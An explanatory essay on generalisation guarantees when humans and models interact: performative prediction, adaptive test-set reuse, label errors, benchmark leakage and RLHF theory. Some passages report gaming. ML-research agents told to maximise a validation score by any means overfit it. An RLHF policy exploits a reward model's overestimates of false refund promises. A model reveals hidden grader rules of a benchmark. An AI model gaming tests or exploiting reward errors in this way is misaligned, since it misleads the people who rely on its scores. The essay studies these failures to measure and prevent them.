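Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. In performative prediction, using a model can change people's outcomes as well as their features. A health forecast can affect a patient's behaviour, and a traffic forecast can affect the traffic. Ben-David and colleagues' bound is hard to use here because it needs data from the setting where the model will be used. Those data don't exist until the company has chosen a model, and each model would produce different data.

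A common response is to retrain whenever the data change. Farina and Perdomo (2026) explain in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that the aim of retraining is stability. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would give the same model again. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower risk when each is measured on the data it produces.

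The bank's cut-off can be stable without being optimal. Suppose the bank starts at 600 and applicants raise their scores only as far as they need to. Nearly all the applicants who report exactly 600 have lower true scores and default, so retraining raises the cut-off to 601. Applicants then aim for 601, and the process repeats. As the cut-off rises, a larger share of the applicants who just reach it will repay. At 610, a slight majority of them will repay, so retraining no longer changes the cut-off. The bank is still wrong about 5% of applicants, whereas it would make no mistakes with a cut-off of 620.

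Retraining may also never settle. For example, a navigation app might estimate the chance of a jam on a certain road. If the estimate is above one half, drivers avoid the road and there is no jam; otherwise they use it and cause one. An app that retrains only on the latest data will alternate between predicting 0 and 1 forever, as Farina and Perdomo show in an abstract version of this example.

Earlier theorems ruled this out by assuming that the loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters and that people respond weakly and smoothly, so small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the data. Decisions based on a cut-off can break the second assumption. Farina and Perdomo mention public schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a set level, so a tiny change in a prediction can determine whether a student gets help.

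They avoid the requirement by choosing at random, for each prediction, among all the models that a no-regret learner has produced. They prove that this mixture is stable, up to an error equal to the learner's average regret, however people respond. Stable means that no single model would have done noticeably better on the data that the mixture produced. In the traffic example, an app that retrains on all past data instead of only the latest day is such a learner, and its estimates settle near one half. But the theorem guarantees only stability, and a stable rule can still be a poor one, as the bank's cut-off of 610 shows.

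### When the sample responds differently from the population

Companies often test a model on a sample of people before releasing it to everyone. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask how misleading such a test can be if predictions change people's behaviour. In the worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true and everyone else makes them wrong. For instance, drivers in San Francisco might confirm a new app's forecasts by following them, and drivers in the rest of the Bay Area might then do the opposite. Retraining on the San Francisco data would make the model look increasingly accurate without improving its predictions for the wider release.

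Rodemann and colleagues limit the damage by counting how many people respond. If m of the n people in the sample change after seeing the predictions, the response rate is m/n. Their simplest bound covers a model that affects only the sample. It limits how far the model's risk in the unaffected population can exceed its error on the changed sample:

gap ≤ sampling term + C × (m/n)^(1/p).

The number p, which is at least 1, depends on the measure of distance between distributions. C depends on how much two people's data can differ, how quickly the loss changes with the data, and how often the company has retrained. As the company retrains, C follows the same kind of sum as Rodemann and Bailie's drift limit, so it can level off, grow steadily or grow exponentially.

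More data shrinks the sampling term but not the second term. If 3% of people respond, the second term is the same for a thousand people as for a million.

When the population responds as well, the company also needs to know the population's response rate. If the sample is random, the company can estimate that rate from it, with the usual margin of error. A test in a single city may not meet that condition, because drivers there may have different alternatives from drivers elsewhere.

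Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bound with records of German job seekers. Employment services may use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets job training, and successful training makes the predictions less accurate. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days, a response rate of 3.0%. With 95% confidence, the gap was at most about 0.30 in log loss, of which 0.01 comes from sampling and 0.29 from the 3% of people whose records changed.

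This is a weak guarantee. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance of staying unemployed has a log loss of 0.69, and if the trained model's loss on the sample were 0.40, the bound would not show that it was better than the 50% model. The bound is loose partly because it allows each change to be as large and as harmful as possible. Rodemann and colleagues call the study an illustration, not an application, because an application would need historical records of predictions. Some of the 1,816 changes may therefore have had nothing to do with a model.

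A second exercise, with 41,585 people, simulated giving training to between 1% and 50% of job seekers, starting with those at the highest predicted risk. In the simulation, the training always worked. The more people the training helped, the looser the bound became, because the model had changed more of the data it was learning from.

They conclude that a company that doesn't know how people respond gets the best guarantee from its first model, trained before any predictions could affect the data. Later rounds still help it estimate the response rate more precisely.

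### When the response is known

Much stronger guarantees are possible if the company knows how predictions affect outcomes. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, study cases where each prediction changes the probability of the outcome by a known linear formula. In one example, a patient's disease would progress with probability p, but a pessimistic prognosis causes stress and raises this to

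(1 − a)p + a,

where a is the strength of the effect. An optimistic prognosis leaves it at p.

With this formula, a hospital can use old records to estimate a new classifier's risk once it starts to affect patients. A pessimistic prognosis will be wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − p), instead of 1 − p, so the hospital gives each false alarm in the old records a weight of 1 − a and each missed case a weight of 1. The average weighted error is an unbiased estimate of the new risk, and the usual uniform convergence argument applies to it. Kirev and colleagues prove that every class that is PAC learnable in the ordinary sense remains PAC learnable under any known shift of this linear kind.

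If the numbers in the formula are uncertain, some error may remain however many old records the hospital has. Suppose the hospital knows only a range for each number, and the lengths of the ranges add up to 0.2. If Kirev and colleagues' method uses the middle of each range, its risk may be up to 20 percentage points higher than that of the best classifier in the class. In the worst case, no method can guarantee a gap of less than 5 percentage points.

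In experiments on credit and income data with simulated responses, the method was more accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy approached 100% when the effect was strongest. It achieved this by predicting outcomes that its own predictions caused. In the hospital example, if a is 1, false alarms don't add to the risk, so a classifier that predicts disease progression for every patient has zero risk.

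## Does a test result still count after people have revised the data in response to it?

Many guarantees for human-in-the-loop systems depend on conditions that a company can't check, such as how people will respond to a model. Most companies therefore keep some labelled examples out of training as a test set and measure the finished model's error on them. This test works no matter how people labelled, chose or rewrote the training data, as does the expert audit of 500 random messages. With 10,000 random, correctly labelled test messages, the measured error is within 0.014 of the risk with 95% probability.

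When the staff act on the test result, they break the condition that choices be fixed in advance. Suppose the filter does badly, so they relabel the invoices in the training data, retrain and test again. They keep the revision if the score improves, then try another. No test message enters the training data, but after a few dozen rounds the filter depends on which messages happened to be in the test set. This is adaptive data analysis, in which earlier results from the same data influence later choices.

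### How quickly the guarantee wears out

If the staff had written down 100 filters before seeing any scores, the union bound would put every measured error within 0.020 of the risk. For 10,000 filters, the margin would be 0.025.

When the staff choose each filter based on earlier scores, the union bound has to cover every filter they might have reached. A test on 10,000 messages has 10,001 possible scores, so there are up to 10,001^99 possibilities for the hundredth filter. Counting them all gives a limit of 0.21. The staff could do about as well by splitting the test set into 100 fresh sets of 100 messages and using each once, which gives a limit of 0.20.

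Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, the worst-case gap for k adaptively chosen filters and n test messages is √(k/n).

| Filters tested on 10,000 messages | Gap if fixed in advance | Scale of the worst-case gap if chosen adaptively |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 1 (no useful guarantee) |

Chance gains can add up when the same test set is used repeatedly. Suppose 100 filters sort mail by tossing a coin, and after testing them all we reverse the answers of any that score below 50%. Each filter now looks slightly better than chance on the test set, and a majority vote of all 100 scores about 53%. With 10,000 such filters the vote scores about 79%, although it will still be right on only half of new mail. Staff who try many useless data revisions and combine the ones that raised the score inflate it in much the same way.

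Somebody who can see the test messages can do even better by changing the answer to one message at a time. If the score rises, the new answer is correct. After about 10,000 tests, they know every correct answer and can submit a perfect set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that reconstructing the data this way takes only one round of adaptivity, because every test except the last can be chosen in advance.

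### Limiting what each answer reveals

Their remedy is to add random noise to the scores so that no single test message has much influence on what the staff see. The noise must satisfy differential privacy, which means that replacing one test message changes the probability of any particular set of noisy scores by a factor of at most e^ε. A small ε means strong protection. A filter that the staff build from these scores is then private too, however they choose it. They can't fit the filter closely to particular test messages, because the scores would have been almost as likely without those messages.

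With 10,000 test messages and ε = 0.03 for the whole series of answers, the chance that the final filter's test error differs from its risk by more than 3 percentage points is at most 0.07%. But if the staff want 100 scores and divide ε equally among them, the simplest way to get this protection adds noise of about 33 percentage points to each score, which makes the scores useless.

Dwork and colleagues prove that more careful accounting allows less noise, so the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy can grow roughly with the square root of the number of questions rather than in direct proportion to it. With another of their methods, the number of examples grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of questions, but the running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes in the data.

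In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) save noise by using the test set only to catch overfitting. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, has access to both the training set and the test set. The company sets a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B, and the algorithm works as follows:

1. Add random noise to T.
2. When the staff submit a filter, compute its error on the training set and on the test set.
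3. If the two differ by less than the noisy threshold, with fresh noise added for this comparison, report the training error.
4. Otherwise, report the test error plus noise, reduce the budget by one, and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

If the filter doesn't overfit, the staff learn only that its training error is about right. The budget therefore limits how often they can catch a filter overfitting, but the number of filters they test can be exponentially large in the size of the test set.

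The theorem requires far more data than most companies have. Even with a budget of one, its formula requires about 5.5 million test messages to keep the answers for 100 filters within 5 percentage points of the risk, with 95% probability. Dwork and colleagues used less strict settings in their experiment than the proof requires.

The experiment used artificial data with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and 10,000 attributes. The labels were random, with each of the two values equally likely, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a vote. This classifier scored over 63% on the test set. With Thresholdout and a threshold of 0.04, the analyst no longer overfitted to the test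 set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 percentage points. In a second experiment, 20 attributes carried some information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

### Counting the possible answers

There is also a way to protect a test set without noise, which is to keep the answers short. If the staff learn only b bits about the test set, they can reach at most 2^b different filters, and the union bound gives

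gap ≤ √((b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

Suppose the staff learn only whether each filter sets a record by beating the best one so far. The first filter always does, so the staff learn at most 99 bits from 100 tests, and the limit falls from 0.21 to 0.060. It falls further if records are rare, because a few records can be arranged in fewer ways. For example, there are about 1.1 billion ways to place six more records among the 99 tests after the first. The limit for the seventh record-setting filter is then 0.036, even after dividing the 5% failure probability among all seven.

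Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tried this on AI agents that do machine-learning research. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus, repeatedly changed a training program and checked the resulting model on a validation set, which is data held out for choosing between models. On all eight tasks, agents that learned only whether a model was the best so far did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw exact scores. On the five classification tasks, the theorem bounded the gap between measured and true accuracy at 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points.

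This kind of protection suits people who revise data, because they mostly need to know whether a revision helped, which is one bit of information. But it prevents them from looking at individual test mistakes, which would reveal far more.

### Correcting the test labels

People also revise the test set itself, usually because its labels contain mistakes. If they look for mistakes only where the model disagrees with the label, they make the model look better than it is.

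Suppose 50 of 1,000 test messages have the wrong label, and the filter misclassifies 100 messages, including 20 of those 50. With only two possible labels, the filter's answers on those 20 match the wrong labels, so the test counts them as correct. The test also counts the filter's 30 correct answers on the other mislabelled messages as mistakes. Adding these 30 to the filter's 80 mistakes on correctly labelled messages gives a measured error of 110 messages, or 11%.

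The staff now recheck the 110 disagreements and correct the 30 wrong labels among them. The measured error falls to 8%, although the true error is 10%. This partial correction leaves the measured error two percentage points off, compared with one point under the original labels.

The corrections can also distort comparisons between filters. Suppose a second filter also misclassifies 100 messages, including 20 of the 30 whose labels the staff corrected, but correctly classifies the 20 that are still mislabelled. Its measured error was 11% before the corrections, the same as the first filter's, but is 12% afterwards. The two filters are equally accurate, yet they now appear to be four percentage points apart.

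The staff can fix this by rechecking a random sample of the messages on which the filter and the label agree. Of these 890 messages, 20 have wrong labels. If the staff recheck 200, they will find four or five wrong labels on average, which scales up to about 20 in all 890. Adding these to the 80 known mistakes brings the estimate back to about 10%, with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points.

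Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give a real example of how much a one-sided check can miss. They used trained models to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used datasets, then had crowd workers check the flagged labels, or a sample of them in the two largest cases. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. For ImageNet, the models flagged 5,440 of 50,000 images, and the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or about 6% of the dataset. Experts then reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen images that the model had not flagged and found problems with 16% of the labels. That raised the estimate for ImageNet to about 20%. (In more than half of these extra cases, the original label was acceptable but another one fitted too.)

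Removing the known errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on the mislabelled images alone, correcting the labels moved the large model NASNet from first place to 29th and the much smaller ResNet-18 from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models may have learned to reproduce systematic labelling mistakes. ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, rose from 20th place to second, but the comparison may be biased because ResNet-50's predictions were used to select these images and suggest new labels.

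A company that only wants to rank models may not need to correct random labelling errors, since with two classes these errors don't change which model is better on average. According to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, when annotators are unreliable, it is best for benchmarking to collect just one label per test item.

### Why reuse has done less harm than it could

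Worst-case theory suggests that scores on public benchmarks should mean very little by now, because researchers have tested models on the same ones for years. In competitions on the website Kaggle, entrants can submit many models and see their scores on a public test set, and the organisers decide the winners on a second test set that they use only once. Dwork and colleagues saw clear evidence of overfitting in these competitions, but *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two sets of results in 120 of them and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

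Recht and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, using the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10. These drops more likely came from slight differences between the new and old images, which break the same-distribution condition, than from reuse of the old test sets. Reuse should have hurt the newest models most, because their designers had the most old scores to learn from, but the ranking stayed much the same, and on CIFAR-10 the better models lost less.

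Several features of ordinary research may explain why reusing test sets did so little damage. Mania and colleagues showed in 2019 that overfitting is more limited when models make similar mistakes, since testing a hundred near-copies carries little more risk than testing one. Feldman and colleagues showed the same year that having many classes also limits overfitting. Researchers also tend to build on a model only if it clearly beats the previous best, so most scores have little influence on what they do next.

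Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful strategies are short. A strategy may consist of a few familiar choices, such as a type of network and a learning rate, and so be too short to hold much information about particular test examples. They had one agent summarise a successful strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave the summary to a fresh agent with no access to the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent's model came within 5% of the original model's performance or beat it.

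They also let some agents see the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on a separate holdout set. Fresh agents given summaries of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce the validation result in each of those 38 cases, but in only 6 of the other 64. This supports the explanation, although the formal guarantee for short summaries is weak. With 5,000 validation examples and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token summary is 0.20, because it has to allow for every possible string of tokens, including nonsense.

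Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured what happens when researchers openly use the test set to choose training settings such as the learning rate. They trained 36,000 models on five image and text tasks, trying 30 random combinations of settings each time. Choosing the best combination on the test set instead of a validation set raised the average measured accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. The rankings barely changed when they tuned every model on the test set, but when they tuned only one model this way, it overtook a rival in 18 of 40 cases.

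Those figures provide little evidence about the adaptive worst case, because the 30 combinations tried in each run did not depend on earlier scores. Only the final choice used the test set. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn from earlier scores could overfit more. People who revise their data after every test are using such a method.

### When the answers have leaked

When developers reuse a test set, the scores give them information about it. A language model can also learn the test questions and answers directly if they are in its training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the main ways this happens. Developers may collect benchmark files from the web, along with blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. They may also fine-tune on similar material or include test items on purpose. Even the first test result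 can then be misleading, and noisy or one-bit scores give no protection because the information never passes through the scores.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes leakage from optimising a model for a benchmark without seeing its test items. One sign of such optimisation is a high score that drops when someone changes the tasks slightly. On 89 programming tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0% after changes to the requirements or the starting code. Some of the drop could also be because the new versions were harder.

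The evidence of leakage is more direct. The researchers tested base models, which have had only their initial training on large amounts of text. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after the answer. Some models then produced other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced both the question and its reference answer in full. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

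To see how much the leaks mattered, the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong and recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last among four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The adjusted scores are not estimates of true ability, because they can be too low if a model would have solved some leaked questions anyway, or too high if it had seen paraphrases that an exact match would miss.

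There are signs of leakage in later stages of training too. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, is to write four-part music, but the instructions don't give the range of each voice. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checks. While solving tasks normally, the model mentioned apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

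A company that uses a language model as its spam filter can avoid leaked answers by testing it on mail that arrived after the model's training ended.

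## Do the guarantees reach language models trained on human preferences?

A spam filter has a right answer for every message, so a test can count its mistakes. A language model that drafts replies to customers has no such answer key, because most complaints have many acceptable replies. Companies therefore show people two replies and ask which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those choices into training:

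1. Take a language model that has already learned to write replies from examples (the reference model). Sample two replies from it for each prompt, and have a member of staff pick the better one.
2. Train a reward model, usually another language model that outputs a single score, to predict the staff's choices.
3. Train a copy of the reference model, called the policy, to write replies that the reward model scores highly, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

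The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the reward. People choose between equally good replies at random, pick a reply with a lead of 1 in 73% of cases, and pick one with a lead of 2 in 88%. If 60% of people prefer A, its lead must be ln(60/40), or 0.41.

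The third step trains the policy to maximise its average reward minus a penalty, which is β times its KL divergence from the reference model. The best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward. If two replies are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward 0.2 higher, then β = 0.1 makes it e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other.

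Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, rearranges this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. Any policy is the best one for some reward. That reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a reply to the reference model's, plus a constant for each prompt that cancels out when people compare two replies. DPO therefore skips the reward model and adjusts the policy until its implied rewards predict the staff's choices.

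We can be much less confident that a policy trained on a reward model will write good replies than that the reward model can predict new choices.

### Predicting the next choice

Predicting which reply a staff member will pick is ordinary classification. Each example is a prompt with two replies, and its label is the reply picked. If the prompts are drawn independently and the reference model writes all the replies, the classical theorems apply. For a list of 2^20 possible reward models, 3,511 comparisons keep the gap between risk and empirical risk within 0.05, as for the word filters.

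For larger classes, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a bound based on Rademacher complexity. In its simplest case, the reward model's expected log loss exceeds that of the best reward model in the class by at most

4 × (Rademacher complexity) + (largest possible loss) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / N)

after N comparisons, with probability 1 − δ. With 100,000 comparisons, a largest loss of 5 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.043. The company can also keep 10,000 comparisons out of training and measure the reward model's accuracy to within 1.4 percentage points.

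Both guarantees concern agreement with the staff about replies that the reference model wrote. The policy will write different replies, because the training is meant to change them.

### A good reward model and a bad policy

Suppose one in a thousand of the reference model's replies promises a refund that the company won't pay. These promises have a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives them 1. Every other reply has a true reward of 0.5, and the reward model scores it correctly. A test on the reference model's replies would hardly register the problem, because only about 0.2% of comparisons involve such a promise. The formula for the best policy gives these results:

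| Model | Share of replies with a false promise | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Policy with β = 0.1 | 12.9% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Policy with β = 0.05 | 95.7% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Training searches for replies with high scores, so it finds the reward model's overestimates however rare they were in the data. Fluri and colleagues put the general point in the title of a 2025 paper: low training error does not guarantee low regret. (Regret is the reward that a policy loses compared with the best one.)

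RLHF can miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training. As Ackermann and colleagues explain, more comparisons bring the reward model closer to the one in its class that best predicts choices between the reference model's replies. If no reward model in the class is right about everything, a different one may be best for the replies that the policy generates.

### Three sources of error

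Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the damage. A policy's score is its average reward minus the penalty, with rewards between 0 and 1. The company measures the score on n prompts with K replies each, using the reward model. With probability 1 − δ, the measured score differs from the true one by at most the sum of three terms:

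- Sampling error: (1 + 2βτ) × (√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2nK)))
- Reward shift: C × (root-mean-square error of the reward model)
- Clipping: β × (average amount clipped)

The penalty for a single reply is β times the logarithm of a ratio, the policy's probability for that reply divided by the reference model's. The number τ is there because programs often clip this logarithm to limit the effect of the few replies with extreme ratios. With τ = 5, a reply that is a million times as likely under the policy as under the reference model counts as if it were 148 times as likely.

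The coverage coefficient, C, measures how far the policy has moved from the data that trained the reward model. It depends on the ratio of each reply's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. C is the square root of the average squared ratio, taken over the reference model's replies. It is 1 if nothing has changed, and 3 if the policy writes only replies of a kind that used to make up one ninth of the total. If the prompts have changed too, C is at most the product of one coefficient for prompts and another for replies.

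With 10,000 prompts, four replies each, β = 0.1, τ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the sampling error is 2 × (0.0148 + 0.0074), or about 0.044. If the reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 and C is 3, reward shift can add 0.3. Clipping adds 0.003 if 1% of replies have a logarithm of 8 and the rest are below 5. A measured score of 0.80 then guarantees a true score of at least about 0.45, which isn't enough to prove that the policy is better than a reference model with a score of 0.50.

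Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce the reward-shift term, which is by far the largest of the three. Using the same 40,000 replies on 40,000 different prompts would cut the sampling error from 0.044 to 0.030 and leave the 0.3 where it is. (Four replies per prompt would be the right number, by Tang and colleagues' rule, if reading a prompt cost eight times as much as writing a reply.)

In the refund example, the reward-shift term is almost exact, which is a reason not to dismiss the 0.3 as worst-case pessimism. The reward model's root-mean-square error is only 0.032. With β = 0.1, C is 4.2, so the term is 0.132, and the reward model overrates the policy by 0.129. With β = 0.05, C is 30, and the term and the actual overestimate are both 0.957.

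The basic theorem covers one policy fixed before the test. If the company saves 100 versions of the policy during training and picks one by its test score, Tang and colleagues' PAC-Bayes version of the theorem applies, and the sampling error rises modestly, from 0.044 to 0.066.

The main difficulty is the reward model's error, which is defined relative to a true reward that nobody observes. Comparisons record only which reply people chose. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, point out that adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt leaves all the choices unchanged, so comparisons can't establish where zero is. The 0.1 in the calculation is therefore an assumption. The company could ask experts to grade some replies on the full scale, but it would then be treating their grades as the true reward.

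Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound without a reward-shift term in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. With n prompts, the gap between their learned policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof uses algorithmic stability and covers policies that haven't finished training. For ordinary gradient ascent, training for T steps adds a term of order T^(−1/4) to the bound. For the stochastic version, which is closer to practice, the term is of order T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many steps.

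But Li and colleagues assume that the true reward of every reply is available during training and is a linear function of known features. Their bound doesn't account for human error because it involves no human judgements. If the prompts are varied enough, a finite number of them identifies the true reward exactly, which would be impossible with noisy choices. The theorem is therefore much better suited to tasks where a program can check the answer than to customer service.

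### Learning from comparisons made in advance

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that never sampling from the policy during training weakens DPO's guarantee. Suppose the reference model writes replies A and B equally often and never writes C, and the staff prefer A two times out of three. A policy that writes A two thirds of the time and B one third fits these choices perfectly. So does a policy that writes A 1% of the time, B 0.5% and C 98.5%, because no comparison includes C and DPO's loss depends only on how the ratio of A to B has changed from the reference model.

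RLHF uses the same comparisons, but it also samples replies from the policy and penalises any that the reference model wouldn't write. A policy that wrote C would receive an infinite penalty. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee finding the best policy. Global coverage means that there is a fixed limit on how many times as likely any possible policy can make a reply as the reference model does. RLHF needs this limit to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

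Even that weaker condition can be hard to meet. A policy with a KL divergence below 1 can write a reply 10% of the time that the reference model would write once in 220,000 tries. The reward model's training data probably contains nothing like that reply. Song and colleagues warn that errors can grow exponentially in such cases, so they assume a reasonably small limit on the ratio instead of deriving one from the penalty.

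They also propose a compromise, HyPO, which trains on the comparisons as DPO does but samples unlabelled replies from the policy to calculate the penalty. It beat DPO at summarising posts and on general chat tests, and needs no extra human labels.

How much does it cost to rely on old comparisons? Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, proved a lower limit for every method that uses only comparisons between the reference model's replies. In the worst case, the expected KL divergence between the ideal policy and the learned one is at least of order

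C / n

for n comparisons, once n is large enough. C is again a measure of coverage, but a different one from Tang and colleagues'. It is the largest factor by which some combination of features varies more among the ideal policy's replies than among the reference model's. If the two policies' parameters are up to a distance R apart, C can be as large as e^R, which is 148 for R = 5 and about 22,000 for R = 10.

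On-policy comparisons, which are fresh comparisons between the current policy's own replies, need far fewer labels. A first batch of roughly C comparisons improves the policy enough that its next replies show more of the differences that matter. The second batch is then more informative, and each round shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor. Getting within ε of the ideal parameters takes on the order of C/ε² labels with old comparisons. With fresh ones, it takes the larger of R²/ε² and C × ln(R/ε), up to logarithmic factors. If R = 10 and ε = 0.1, old comparisons require 2.2 million labels and fresh ones about 100,000, ignoring constants.

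Both approaches need about C comparisons to get started. If good replies are very rare at first, people have to read many bad ones. Kim and colleagues avoid this with a hybrid method that takes half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed set of replies. The fixed set is chosen before training to cover every direction in which the features can vary. In theory, the method needs only two rounds, and the number of labels it needs does not depend on C.

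These results assume the Bradley–Terry model, rewards that are linear in known features, and judges whose choices follow the true reward. People are too slow to label a new batch after every update, so another AI model often does it. Kim and colleagues note that the policy will then converge to that model's preferences, even if they differ from the true reward.

### Reweighting and pessimism

A company that can't afford new comparisons can reweight the old ones. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model during policy training and give most weight to comparisons between replies that the current policy would write. Active learning uses the same importance weighting. If the policy is now ten times as likely as before to write each of two replies, their comparison gets a weight of 10 × 10 = 100.

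With these weights, the reward model converges to the best one in its class for the policy's replies, which even unlimited data could not ensure without them. However, weighting multiplies the bound from the start of this section by the largest weight. If the largest weight is 100, the same guarantee requires 10,000 times as many comparisons, and the weights for whole replies can easily be much larger.

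In experiments on summarising posts with the small language model Pythia 1B, the method raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62.9% to 73.6%, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results instead, the share rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

The theorem explains little of this improvement. Ackermann and colleagues kept the weights manageable by raising them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They also measured the penalty from the latest policy, instead of the original reference model, after each retraining. In a single-run comparison, this second change alone, without any reweighting, raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain from the full method, which reached 71.7%.

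When data are sparse, the company can also use pessimism, which means choosing the reply with the highest lower confidence limit rather than the highest estimated reward. A reply with an estimate of 0.8 ± 0.1 then beats one with 0.9 ± 0.4. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, credit Banghua Zhu and colleagues with the first proof, in 2023, that pessimism can be necessary. For linear rewards, a policy trained on the unadjusted estimates can fail even though the estimates converge, while a pessimistic policy succeeds if the data cover the good replies.

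Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. They prove that plain estimates are enough and that the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the shortfall from the best possible score. The results differ because their score includes the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can make a reply at most e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference model does, so its replies never fall entirely outside the data.

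That limit is 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. The same factor appears in Wu and colleagues' bound for learning from fresh comparisons. Kim and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. The theorem is correct, but it guarantees very little when the penalty is that weak, and I would not take it as a reason to ignore uncertainty about rare replies.

### Careless judges and divided ones

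When judges make random mistakes, the main effect is that training needs more data, as with spam labels. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) study DPO and similar methods when each recorded choice is flipped with probability q. If q is well below one half, the trained model can still predict nearly every true preference. In harder cases, the number of comparisons has to grow at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2q)², the factor that Angluin and Laird found for ordinary labels. Im and Li cite estimates that over 25% of the choices in HH-RLHF, a popular public dataset, are noise, and a rate of 25% gives a factor of 4.

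The theorem covers a much simpler task than writing replies. It assumes that every prompt has the same two possible answers, that the model's internal representations of the prompts form two tight clusters, one for each correct answer, and that training stops after a limited number of steps. The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B on statements about behaviours such as wanting to remove safety precautions. The model stayed accurate with more flipped labels when a behaviour's clusters were further apart, as the theory predicts.

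Some judges are also more careful than others. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by each judge's reliability score. If one reply's reward is 1 higher than the other's, a judge with a reliability of 2 picks it 88% of the time, and a judge with 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A judge with a negative score tends to pick the worse reply.

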